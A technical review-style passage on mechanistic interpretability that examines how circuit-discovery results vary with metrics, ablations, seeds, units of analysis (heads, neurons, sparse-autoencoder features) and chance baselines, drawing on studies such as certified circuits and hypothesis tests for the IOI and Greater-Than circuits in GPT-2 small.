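A fixed program translated each circuit into a statement for the person overseeing the system. It named the part of the model that dominated the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and described the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the chance that two different specifications lead to different statements. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications give statement $c$, it is

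$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)} .$$

This gives the 73.2% reported earlier. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the specifications, and "late layers, sparse" came from 28.5%. Mahale regards these as contradictory, but both could be fair descriptions, since a few edges near the output can belong to a large circuit that lies mostly in the early layers. Still, someone who received only one would get a very different idea of the model depending on which one it was. Under the most lenient of the pre-registered rules, a statement is fit to file if at least 80% of the specifications agree on it.

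Fixing one choice for everybody would not have solved the problem:

| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Kind of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Version of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

The metric matters most here, and in earlier work Edge Pruning's circuits also depended heavily on the training target. A regulator who looked only at the circuits would probably have standardised something other than the metric, because the combination of ablation and corrupted prompt explained 78.8% of the variance in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale) and the metric explained 0.7%.

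### The effect of circuit size

The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and this range affects nearly every result. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, but this reflects differences in size at least as much as differences in location. A 10-edge circuit inside a 10,000-edge circuit has an overlap of only 0.1%. Given the number of circuits of each size, about 47% of the pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4% even if one circuit had contained the other.

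When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%, or 27.1% when the statement also left out the sparse-to-distributed label. Equal-sized pairs with up to 2,000 edges still led to different statements about 45% of the time, whereas all the circuits with 5,000 edges led to one statement, as did all those with 10,000, probably because circuits that large reach nearly every part of the model.

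Size also distorted the comparison with chance. Mahale drew random sets of edges with the same sizes as the circuits and turned them into statements in the same way. With size held fixed, the real circuits had a lower flip rate than the random sets (27.5% against 42.3%). With all sizes pooled, the random sets had the lower rate (67.7% against 73.2%), but a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLP blocks, so it can lead to only one statement. At 10 edges, where random sets have no such advantage, the rates were 45% for the real circuits and 73% for the random sets. So the searches pick up something about the model, but too little for analysts to agree on which layers matter.

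The study covers one model and one task. A replication on Pythia-160M was planned but had not begun when Mahale published the results in August 2026. The threshold rule rejected 52% of the specifications overall, but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, a metric for how much performance the model loses without the circuit. It rejected between 63% and 78% of those that used the other three metrics, so comprehensiveness accounts for about half the remaining results instead of a quarter. All the searches used gradient-based scores, so the figures don't apply to ACDC or to learned masks.

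### Are the circuits interchangeable?

Phantom specialization, as Makou and colleagues describe it, could explain results like these, since the analysts would merely have found different versions of one mechanism. Mahale tested this by checking whether two circuits get the same prompts right. On average, the two circuits in a pair were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts.

Two circuits can reach that figure without having anything in common. Suppose each is right on 72% of prompts, independently of the other. Both will be right on $0.72^2 = 51.8\%$ of prompts and both wrong on $0.28^2 = 7.8\%$, so they will agree on 59.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance, as a share of the greatest possible excess:

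$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.603 - 0.597}{1 - 0.597} \approx 0.015 .$$

Mahale found a kappa of 0.015 overall and no more than 0.047 at any circuit size, where 1 would mean that the circuits succeeded and failed on exactly the same prompts. Mahale concluded that the circuits are not interchangeable.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because kappa can be close to zero even when two circuits work equally well and either could be used for the task. Two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts and make independent mistakes agree on 90.5% of prompts, yet their kappa is 0, because kappa measures only whether they share their few mistakes. Makou and colleagues' circuits also often had the same accuracy but got different prompts right.

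The smallest circuits were right only 51% of the time, which is about chance for a choice between two names. About a third of all the circuits had 10 edges. If two circuits can't do the task, differences between them are weak evidence about whether the model has several ways of doing it. The heavy weight on comprehensiveness may partly explain the low accuracy, since removing a few edges can damage the model even if those edges can't do the task alone.

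It isn't clear how many edges a working circuit needs. Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, and even with 6,000 edges their average circuit missed the model's effect by more than 20%. Méloux and colleagues report IOI circuits of about 20 edges in the same model whose answers differed from the model's on only 11% of prompts. The two studies score circuits differently, so the number of edges needed for IOI can range from about 20 to more than 6,000 depending on the metric.

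The two sides also varied different things. Makou and colleagues changed the words in a copying task and kept the search settings fixed, while Mahale changed the settings, including the ablation. By Miller and colleagues' reasoning, circuits found with different ablations may be solving different tasks, in which case there is no reason to expect them to be interchangeable. The search method probably matters too. Makou and colleagues mostly used ACDC, and in the larger models their EAP-IG circuits did much worse than ACDC circuits of the same size.

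So the low kappa doesn't refute Makou and colleagues, and their results don't show that Mahale's circuits share a mechanism. A fairer test would use only those of Mahale's circuits that are similar in size and do IOI well under a single ablation. It would compare their logit differences on each prompt, because scoring answers only as right or wrong discards most of the information about how similarly two circuits behave.

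### Better scores and separate templates

Some researchers have responded by making the search more stable. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, a version of edge attribution patching based on a quantity called conductance. Over $K$ steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, EAP-IG averages the slope of the metric $M$ and multiplies it by the total change in an edge's signal $a$. Conductance multiplies each slope by the change in the signal during that step:

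$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}, \qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,(a^{k+1} - a^k) .$$

Suppose the signal rises from 0 to 9 in a first step, where the slope is 0, and from 9 to 10 in a second step, where the slope is 1. The output rises only in the second step, by 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 10 by the average slope of 0.5, which gives 5. CEAP multiplies each step's change by that step's slope and adds the results, which gives $0 \times 9 + 1 \times 1 = 1$, the true effect. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches by their true effects, while the EAP-IG score sometimes doesn't.

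They tested both methods on GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each template of each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more, but were not consistently more faithful, so the improvement is in repeatability. In the two-edge network from the beginning, where either edge is enough, CEAP gives both edges a score of 0.5, however often one repeats the search. If the circuit may contain only one edge, these equal scores give no reason to choose one over the other.

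Wu and colleagues had good reason to treat templates separately. The circuits they found for individual prompts grouped by template, and some groups shared almost no edges. In the subject–verb task, they also applied circuits from one prompt to another. One pair of circuits, from "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", had an overlap of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct verb form a probability 0.120 higher than the wrong form, and the prompt's own circuit gave it one 0.072 higher. The first prompt's circuit gave the wrong form a probability 0.224 higher than the correct one.

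This result comes from only one pair of prompts, but it is more direct evidence against interchangeable circuits than a low kappa, because the borrowed circuit reverses the behaviour. It doesn't contradict the results on word frequency, where only the words in the template changed. Circuits may well be interchangeable only within a template.

Sparse training didn't remove the differences. Wu and colleagues tested OpenAI's sparse models on closing a quotation, using circuits that kept about 5% of the edges. Circuits from different templates overlapped by 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in the dense model closest to it in performance. Making the sparse models sparser raised this overlap, but it also raised the overlap between circuits for different tasks, so the models may have been reusing the same parts for more purposes. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be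 out of reach, because one can express a task in countless templates.

### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee against changes in the data. Their procedure can be wrapped around any search method. It deletes each prompt from the dataset with some probability $p$, runs the search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. An edge is certified as part of the circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and certified as outside it if it is absent from more than that share. The procedure abstains on all other edges and leaves them out. The guarantee covers any combination of up to

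$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements of prompts. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts with $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.90$, which gives $r = 9$. Each run therefore saw only about five prompts.

Their proof establishes something slightly weaker than their claim that no such edit changes the certified circuit. After nine edits, an edge that had appeared in 90% of the runs could fall to about 53%. That is still a majority, so the edge could not switch from inside the circuit to outside. But it is below the threshold for a new certificate, so a new run of the procedure might abstain on that edge and return a smaller circuit.

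Certification also made the circuits smaller. On IOI, the certified circuit kept 12.9% of the edges, while plain EAP-IG needed 30% to reach the same perfect accuracy. On Greater-Than, the figures were 1% and 4%. In image classifiers, certified circuits mostly overlapped more than ordinary ones when Anani and colleagues repeated the search on unfamiliar kinds of images. This suggests that many of the edges that appear in some searches but not others are unnecessary, which gives some support to the view that a definite circuit exists despite this variation.

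The guarantee holds for one search method with one ablation, metric and target size. In Mahale's grid, fixing the sample of prompts lowered the flip rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so nearly all the disagreement came from choices that the certificate doesn't cover. A certified circuit also may not be unique. In the two-edge network, if ACDC ran with a fixed order, the result would be certified whichever edge it kept.

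### Circuits with proofs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove guarantees about a circuit's behavior by joining a copy of the circuit to the full network and using a verifier, a program that can prove bounds on a network's output. The first kind of guarantee is that the circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the network's for every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ slightly from a given one. The second kind, which covers ablation, is that the outputs stay close when the missing parts are replaced with any values that some input in the region could have produced.

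Ordinary circuits often fail these tests. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, circuits that Hadad and colleagues had checked only on sample images met the first guarantee 19% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, circuits met the second guarantee 46% of the time when chosen with zero ablation and 33% when chosen with mean ablation. The verified searches succeeded every time and found circuits of similar size. However, they took much longer, up to about 90 minutes per circuit instead of a fraction of a second, and Hadad and colleagues have applied them only to small image networks.

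The second guarantee is the closest anyone has come to solving the problem that Miller and colleagues identified, because it makes a circuit's faithfulness independent of the exact replacement value within a stated range. Several different circuits can still have the same guarantee. Hadad and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a small network whose output is always its second input, $x_2$. It combines six nodes by XOR:

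| Node | Value |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $x_2$ |
| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | $x_1$ |
| $v_4$ and $v_5$ | $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ |
| $v_6$ | always 0 |

The node $v_1$ alone gives exactly the right output on every input. So does $v_2$ with $v_4$, because the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. The same reasoning applies to $v_2$ with $v_5$, $v_3$ with $v_4$, and $v_3$ with $v_5$. None of these five circuits contains a smaller circuit that works.

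One could insist on the circuit with the fewest nodes, which here is $v_1$. Hadad and colleagues compute a lower bound on the size of any circuit that meets the guarantees, and in some of their runs the circuit they had found matched this bound. In those runs, no smaller circuit meets the guarantees, but others of the same size could, as in the two-edge network.

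## Whether the answer depends on the units of analysis

The tests of thresholds, ablations and metrics mostly used circuits built from attention heads and MLP blocks. Researchers can also build circuits from single neurons or learned features. Li and Subramani (2026) compared these options in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* and found that the choice affects which tests a circuit passes.

### Consistent or specific, but rarely both

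Li and Subramani look for two properties. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across prompts within a task. It is specific if removing it harms performance on its task more than removing other tasks' circuits does.

They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of science exam questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every unit with EAP-IG and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit $C_i$. The task circuit $S$ contains the units that appear in at least half of these. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

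$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|} .$$

To measure specificity, they set a task circuit to zero and recorded the loss of accuracy on 200 new prompts. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5} \sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B .$$

If removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 80 points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 50 points on average, the gap is 30 points. The full analysis was repeated with relevance patching (RelP), a gradient method that treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear when it traces scores backwards.

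| Measure | Search method | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Average specificity gap | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons were specific but inconsistent. Mean ablation gave the same result. The search method also affected the coarse circuits more than the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23.

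### Why coarse circuits overlap

Part of the explanation is the small number of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a 10% circuit has 24 parts. EAP-IG gives MLP blocks the highest scores, and in this model they made up 93.5% of the average task circuit. Two 24-part circuits made only of MLP blocks would share at least 22 of the 26, an overlap of 85%, however different the tasks were. Removing either circuit would also switch off nearly every MLP block in the model and ruin almost any ability, so a specificity gap near zero was close to inevitable.

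Counting alone doesn't fully explain the small gaps, because heads made up more than half of most circuits in the Llama and Qwen models, and the gaps there were also small (at most 2.7 points with EAP-IG). In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were heads, one of which attended mostly to the start-of-text token. Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks do general work that every task needs, such as storing facts. A block in Gemma 2 2B also contains 9,216 neurons, so two tasks can rely on the same block but different neurons.

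Li and Subramani's circuits are sets of nodes that keep all the edges between them, so, like source-level evaluation, they can't show differences in wiring between two tasks. When Li and Subramani removed only the parts that one task's circuit had and another's lacked, addition lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%. At least one task, addition, therefore had heads or blocks of its own.

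Neuron reuse is low, but well above chance. If the top 10% of neurons were drawn at random for each prompt, practically none would appear in half of 1,000 prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, an average of 2,242 did. Across the models, removing the recurring neurons hurt task performance far more than removing random ones. So the recurring neurons matter, but they make up little of any one prompt's circuit.

### Features from a learned dictionary

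Learned features are supposed to offer units that are finer than blocks and more meaningful than neurons. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero, then rebuilds $x$ by adding up one direction per feature:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Training makes $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while limiting the number of active features, either through a penalty or by keeping only the $k$ strongest (a TopK autoencoder). A transcoder is similar, but learns to approximate an MLP block's computation instead of reconstructing an activation. Either way, the researcher has to train a second network, with its own size, sparsity and random seed.

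Li and Subramani repeated their tests on Gemma 2 2B with features from ready-made autoencoders. The feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and more than 90% for heads and blocks, and the specificity gaps were nearly equal. The feature circuits had about a tenth as many units as the neuron circuits, but much of this difference comes from the cut-off, which kept 10% of all 239,616 neurons but only 10% of the features that differed between the clean and corrupted prompts. Between 10,700 and 31,100 features differed per prompt.

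The larger difficulty is that the features themselves vary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries only add features to those in smaller ones. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. For example, the 1,536-feature dictionary has a feature for "make sure" that has no counterpart in the 768-feature dictionary. Others made the reconstruction worse because they repeated information the smaller dictionary already captured. These included features that had split off from a single broader feature and features that combined several others.

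Training for sparsity encourages features that combine concepts. Suppose that texts come in ten languages and on ten topics. A dictionary of 20 features can describe any text with two active features, one for the language and one for the topic. A dictionary of 100 features needs only one, because it has a separate feature for each pair, such as French cookery. The second dictionary is sparser, so training favours it, although it conveys no more information.

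To test whether features in large dictionaries are combinations of simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of one dictionary. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, German things and words that start with a capital E. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so its decomposition is incomplete, but it is still hard to see the Einstein feature as a basic unit. They recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

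### The same dictionary size, another seed

Dictionaries of the same size differ as well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on identical data, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its counterpart. The pairs shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 32,000 features, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in one Pythia dictionary had no match in any other.

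Some of the unmatched features had clear, accurate descriptions, so researchers can't identify seed-dependent features by checking whether they make sense. Two researchers who use different seeds also have to match their features before they can calculate the edge overlap of their circuits, and many features will have no match.

Two dictionaries can describe the same activations with different features. If activations vary within a plane, one autoencoder might learn three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another might learn three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can reconstruct every point in the plane. But each direction is 60° from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by the usual cut-off for matching features, the two dictionaries share no features.

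In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found signs that features in GPT-2 can vary between runs even when the space they occupy is stable. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features occupied a space with fewer dimensions, and this space was closely matched across runs. The same happened in synthetic data, where the autoencoders reliably recovered features that pointed in independent directions but not those crowded into a plane. The researchers caution that this may not explain every unstable feature.

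The unstable features also mattered less. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. A feature circuit made mostly of stable features might therefore stay much the same when the seed changes, though they didn't test circuits.

### Making dictionaries agree

One way to make features more stable is to combine several training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many autoencoders, selected those that recurred most often, and used them as the starting point for a short training run. The resulting dictionary had far fewer unstable features and rebuilt activations about as well as an ordinary one. With more training alone, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

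Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat agreement between runs as a basic requirement and can already achieve much of it. For TopK autoencoders on language-model activations, they report an average cosine similarity of 0.80 after pairing the features one to one. This is compatible with the lower counts of shared features, because the average would also be 0.80 if 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest had 0.40.

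They also adapt a theorem about when a sparse dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its features. Every activation must be an exact sum of at most $k$ features, and no two choices of features and strengths may give the same activation. (Three directions in one plane break this second condition.) The data must also be varied enough, which the theorem guarantees with a suitable set of

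$$k \binom{d}{k}^2$$

examples for a dictionary of $d$ features. In Song and colleagues' synthetic test, with 16 features and three active at a time, this comes to 940,800. They used only 50,000, and the autoencoder still recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, so the number is more than one needs. For 16,384 features with 64 active, it is about $10^{363}$. The theorem shows that a unique dictionary is possible, but gives no assurance about a real one.

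Results also differ on which kind of autoencoder is most consistent. In Song and colleagues' synthetic test, TopK did much better than the older kind, which uses a sparsity penalty and scored 0.63. Paulo and Belrose found the older kind more stable on real models, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues, though it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

### The case for neurons

Using a network's own neurons as the units of analysis requires no second training run. Researchers largely stopped using them because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which many features share the same neurons.

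*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether this makes neurons unsuitable for circuits. For subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfectly faithful, and removing those neurons eliminated nearly all of the behaviour. Circuits of autoencoder features with the same performance were no smaller.

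Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because they used the coordinates of an MLP block's output, each of which mixes many neurons. When Arora and colleagues measured the neurons themselves, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. Scoring them with RelP closed the remaining gap. The researchers suggest that neurons do better because the block's nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately, unlike the output coordinates. If so, neurons are not an arbitrary choice of axes.

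Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which formed groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. These groups match those that Anthropic researchers had found with learned features in another model, which suggests that neurons and learned features can reveal the same steps. But Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand, and their account leaves out the other 234.

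The circuits in this work are much smaller than those of Li and Subramani, whose smallest cut-off, 1%, still keeps about 2,400 neurons per prompt in Gemma 2 2B. Some of the low reuse Li and Subramani found could therefore come from neurons that contribute little and whose ranks change by chance.

Cammarata argues more broadly that the classic evidence for superposition was misread. One of the main examples, from "Zoom In", was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there. Cammarata, who helped to find that circuit, now reports that nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from that combination. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a network of the same size, trained on the same data, with ordinary improvements to the architecture.

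In Cammarata's account, most neurons that still look mixed began with one meaning and expanded from it. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) had one main function, and another 7% had two related ones. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single thing, so this method has a threshold too.

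In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B more directly. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers on each pass raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. They grouped the ways each neuron takes part in circuits and found that most neurons had a single role or one dominant role. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model using only a description could distinguish a passage that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. Random text is easy to rule out, but in a stricter test, simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it.

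Ablation tests are the better evidence, because good descriptions are possible even when there is little to describe. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features from an untrained GPT-2 could also get high-scoring descriptions, although few of those features recurred across seeds. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

Neurons that are easy to interpret don't necessarily make circuits more consistent. Cammarata reports that when an image network has more capacity, several neurons for particular kinds of car replace a general car neuron. A model would then use different neurons for two prompts about different kinds of car, even if it handled both in the same way. This resembles feature splitting in larger dictionaries and could partly explain the low reuse of neurons.

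### The task as a unit

A researcher also decides which prompts belong to one task. At the neuron level, only the circuits for easy and hard science questions overlapped much, which suggests that these two benchmark tasks are more like one.

IOI, in contrast, may be too broad. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found 256 features that appeared in at least half of the IOI circuits. Removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. But when they removed each prompt's own top 10% of features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary by prompt. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a prompt's top 10% contains more than 1,000 features, several times the size of the shared set.

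Researchers who average over indirect object identification (IOI) prompts to find a feature circuit may keep the features for the shared template and lose the features for particular names, which determine the answer. Averaging is less of a problem for circuits of attention heads, because a name mover head can copy any name. The same prompts can therefore share one circuit of heads but need many circuits of features.

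If researchers keep dividing the prompts, each prompt could end up with its own circuit, and researchers would learn nothing from these circuits about what the prompts have in common. Earlier work found that IOI circuits for single prompts group by template, and that the three-edge core of GPT-2's sheaves was no longer necessary once researchers separated the two name orders.

### How flexible the map may be

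Neurons and learned directions are both ways of locating an algorithm's variables in a network. With neurons, the map from network to algorithm assigns certain neurons to each variable. With directions, the map first rotates the activations, which is a linear operation. Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any algorithm can be aligned with almost any network if the map may be any invertible function.

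The proof assumes, among other things, that a layer's activations still identify the input and that some setting of them can produce each possible output. An unrestricted map can then act as a lookup table. It can identify the prompt from the activations, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and store it in a chosen coordinate. When a researcher changes that coordinate, the inverse map can select activations that produce the answer the algorithm would give. The algorithm then matches the model perfectly, even though the map, rather than the model, computes the variable.

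Sutter and colleagues showed the effect on a small network that decides whether two comparisons, $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_3 = x_4$, have the same result. With linear maps, the match with an algorithm that computes both comparisons fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network held them. The match was nearly perfect in every layer with nonlinear maps, so it no longer indicated a location. Even on untrained networks, the most flexible map matched the algorithm on more than 80% of interventions on held-out examples, so testing on new inputs wasn't enough to expose the problem.

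Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test somewhat informative again, because it can then fail. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer nonlinear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned the task. A linear map came close only in the fully trained model, and its match improved roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

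But there is evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss these. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Researchers who train classifiers to read information from a network's activations had the same dispute, and some responded by checking how much a classifier could memorise. The equivalent here is to check whether the same kind of map also fits an untrained model. On IOI, the eight-layer map does, but the linear map does not.

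## Whether circuits beat the right chance baseline

Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained model shows what a method produces when there is nothing to find. Circuit researchers usually settle for the easier check of whether a circuit does better than random subgraphs with the same number of edges. All 75 copying circuits that Makou and colleagues found passed this check. The strength of this evidence depends on what the researcher randomises.

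### Four baselines for one circuit

| Baseline | What varies | Claim that a circuit refutes by failing to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges, same number | Which edges the subgraph has | The choice of edges matters |
| Random edges, matched by layer and connectivity | Which components the edges connect at each depth | These particular components matter |
| Same search on an untrained network | The weights | Training created what the search found |
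| Same search with shuffled labels | The right answers | The circuit reflects this task and not just the flexibility of the search |

*MechRL* (2026), which trains reinforcement learning agents to search for circuits, uses the baseline in the top row. It swaps in a random subgraph of the same size to check that the choice of edges matters, not only their number. This baseline is easy to beat. In GPT-2 small, only 157 of the 32,491 edges lead to the output. A random set of 100 edges has about a 62% chance of containing none of those 157, in which case its output is the same as on the corrupted prompt, whichever other edges it contains. A circuit can therefore beat many random subgraphs just by being connected to the output.

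Matching the random edges by layer and connectivity removes this advantage. For example, the three-edge IOI sheaf's path to the output runs through head 7 of layer 10. A matched alternative would keep the same path but replace head 7 with one of the 11 other heads in that layer, and a researcher could test them all. If several did about as well, the sheaf would be poor evidence that head 7 has a special role.

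Neither kind of random subgraph accounts for the search itself, which picks the best of a huge number of candidates. Accounting for it requires repeating the whole search where it should fail. Conmy and colleagues did this in 2023 for induction, the task of continuing a repeated sequence, by running three search methods on both trained and "reset" networks. All three achieved a much lower KL divergence on the trained networks, so they detected something produced by training. But two of them, subnetwork probing (which learns a mask) and a method that ranks heads by importance and keeps the top few, could also partly fit the reset networks, especially with zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues concluded that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. The sheaves in GPT-2 small also come from learned masks and zero ablation, so they would be good candidates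 for the same test.

The usual rescaled faithfulness score is unreliable for an untrained network because it divides by the difference between the network's clean and corrupted scores. That difference is close to zero, since the network has no preference for "Mary" over "John". A circuit could also match an untrained model perfectly without doing the task at all. The comparison makes more sense with a score such as accuracy, which doesn't depend on what the full model does.

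For shuffled labels, one could flip a coin for each IOI prompt to decide which name counts as right, and then search for a circuit that gives those answers. No circuit can beat 50% on fresh prompts, because nothing in the prompt predicts the coin. The informative number is the accuracy on the prompts used in the search. A hundred prompts have about $10^{30}$ possible sets of answers, while GPT-2 small has more than $10^{1900}$ subgraphs with 1,000 edges, so a flexible search might fit many of them. (A search that tries to match the model's own output has no labels to shuffle, but a researcher could pair each prompt with the output for another.)

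Cross-task tests come fairly close to this baseline. In one chat model studied in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, the arithmetic circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.04 on IOI, where 1 is the full model's performance. The IOI circuit scored 1.06 on IOI and 0.15 on arithmetic. These two circuits are specific to their tasks, but the tests don't measure how well the search would do on a task with no rule behind it.

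### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests and applied three strict ones to six circuits from earlier research.

The equivalence test compares the scores of the circuit and the full model on each prompt. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the two count as equivalent when

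$$\left| P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| < 0.1 ,$$

so that each wins between 40% and 60% of the time. The test ignores how large the differences are. A circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 too low on every prompt fails, while one that is 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the rest passes.

The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's score still depends statistically on the full model's score. If the circuit contained everything relevant to the task, the two scores should be independent.

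For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues estimated how much removing an unnecessary edge changes the score. They added a random path from input to output to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded the change. They repeated this many times to get a reference distribution, and required that removing any edge of the real circuit have a larger effect than 90% of those removals.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
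|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversing a list | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, proportion of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring completion | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two Tracr circuits are correct by construction, so the fact that they passed suggests that the tests are reasonable. The induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers, and the two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's with little loss of faithfulness. However, passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant evidence of a problem, and circuits pass more easily when fewer prompts are used. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these two tests miss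 a real difference.

They also ran more lenient tests against random circuits, which they built from complete paths between input and output. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges. This isn't very surprising, because even random circuits that large nearly always lack part of the IOI circuit. The IOI circuit has 1,041 edges by Conmy and colleagues' count, and if a random circuit kept each edge with a probability of 90%, the chance that it kept all of them would be about $10^{-48}$. The comparison is good evidence that the IOI circuit isn't an arbitrary subgraph, but another small circuit could have passed the same test.

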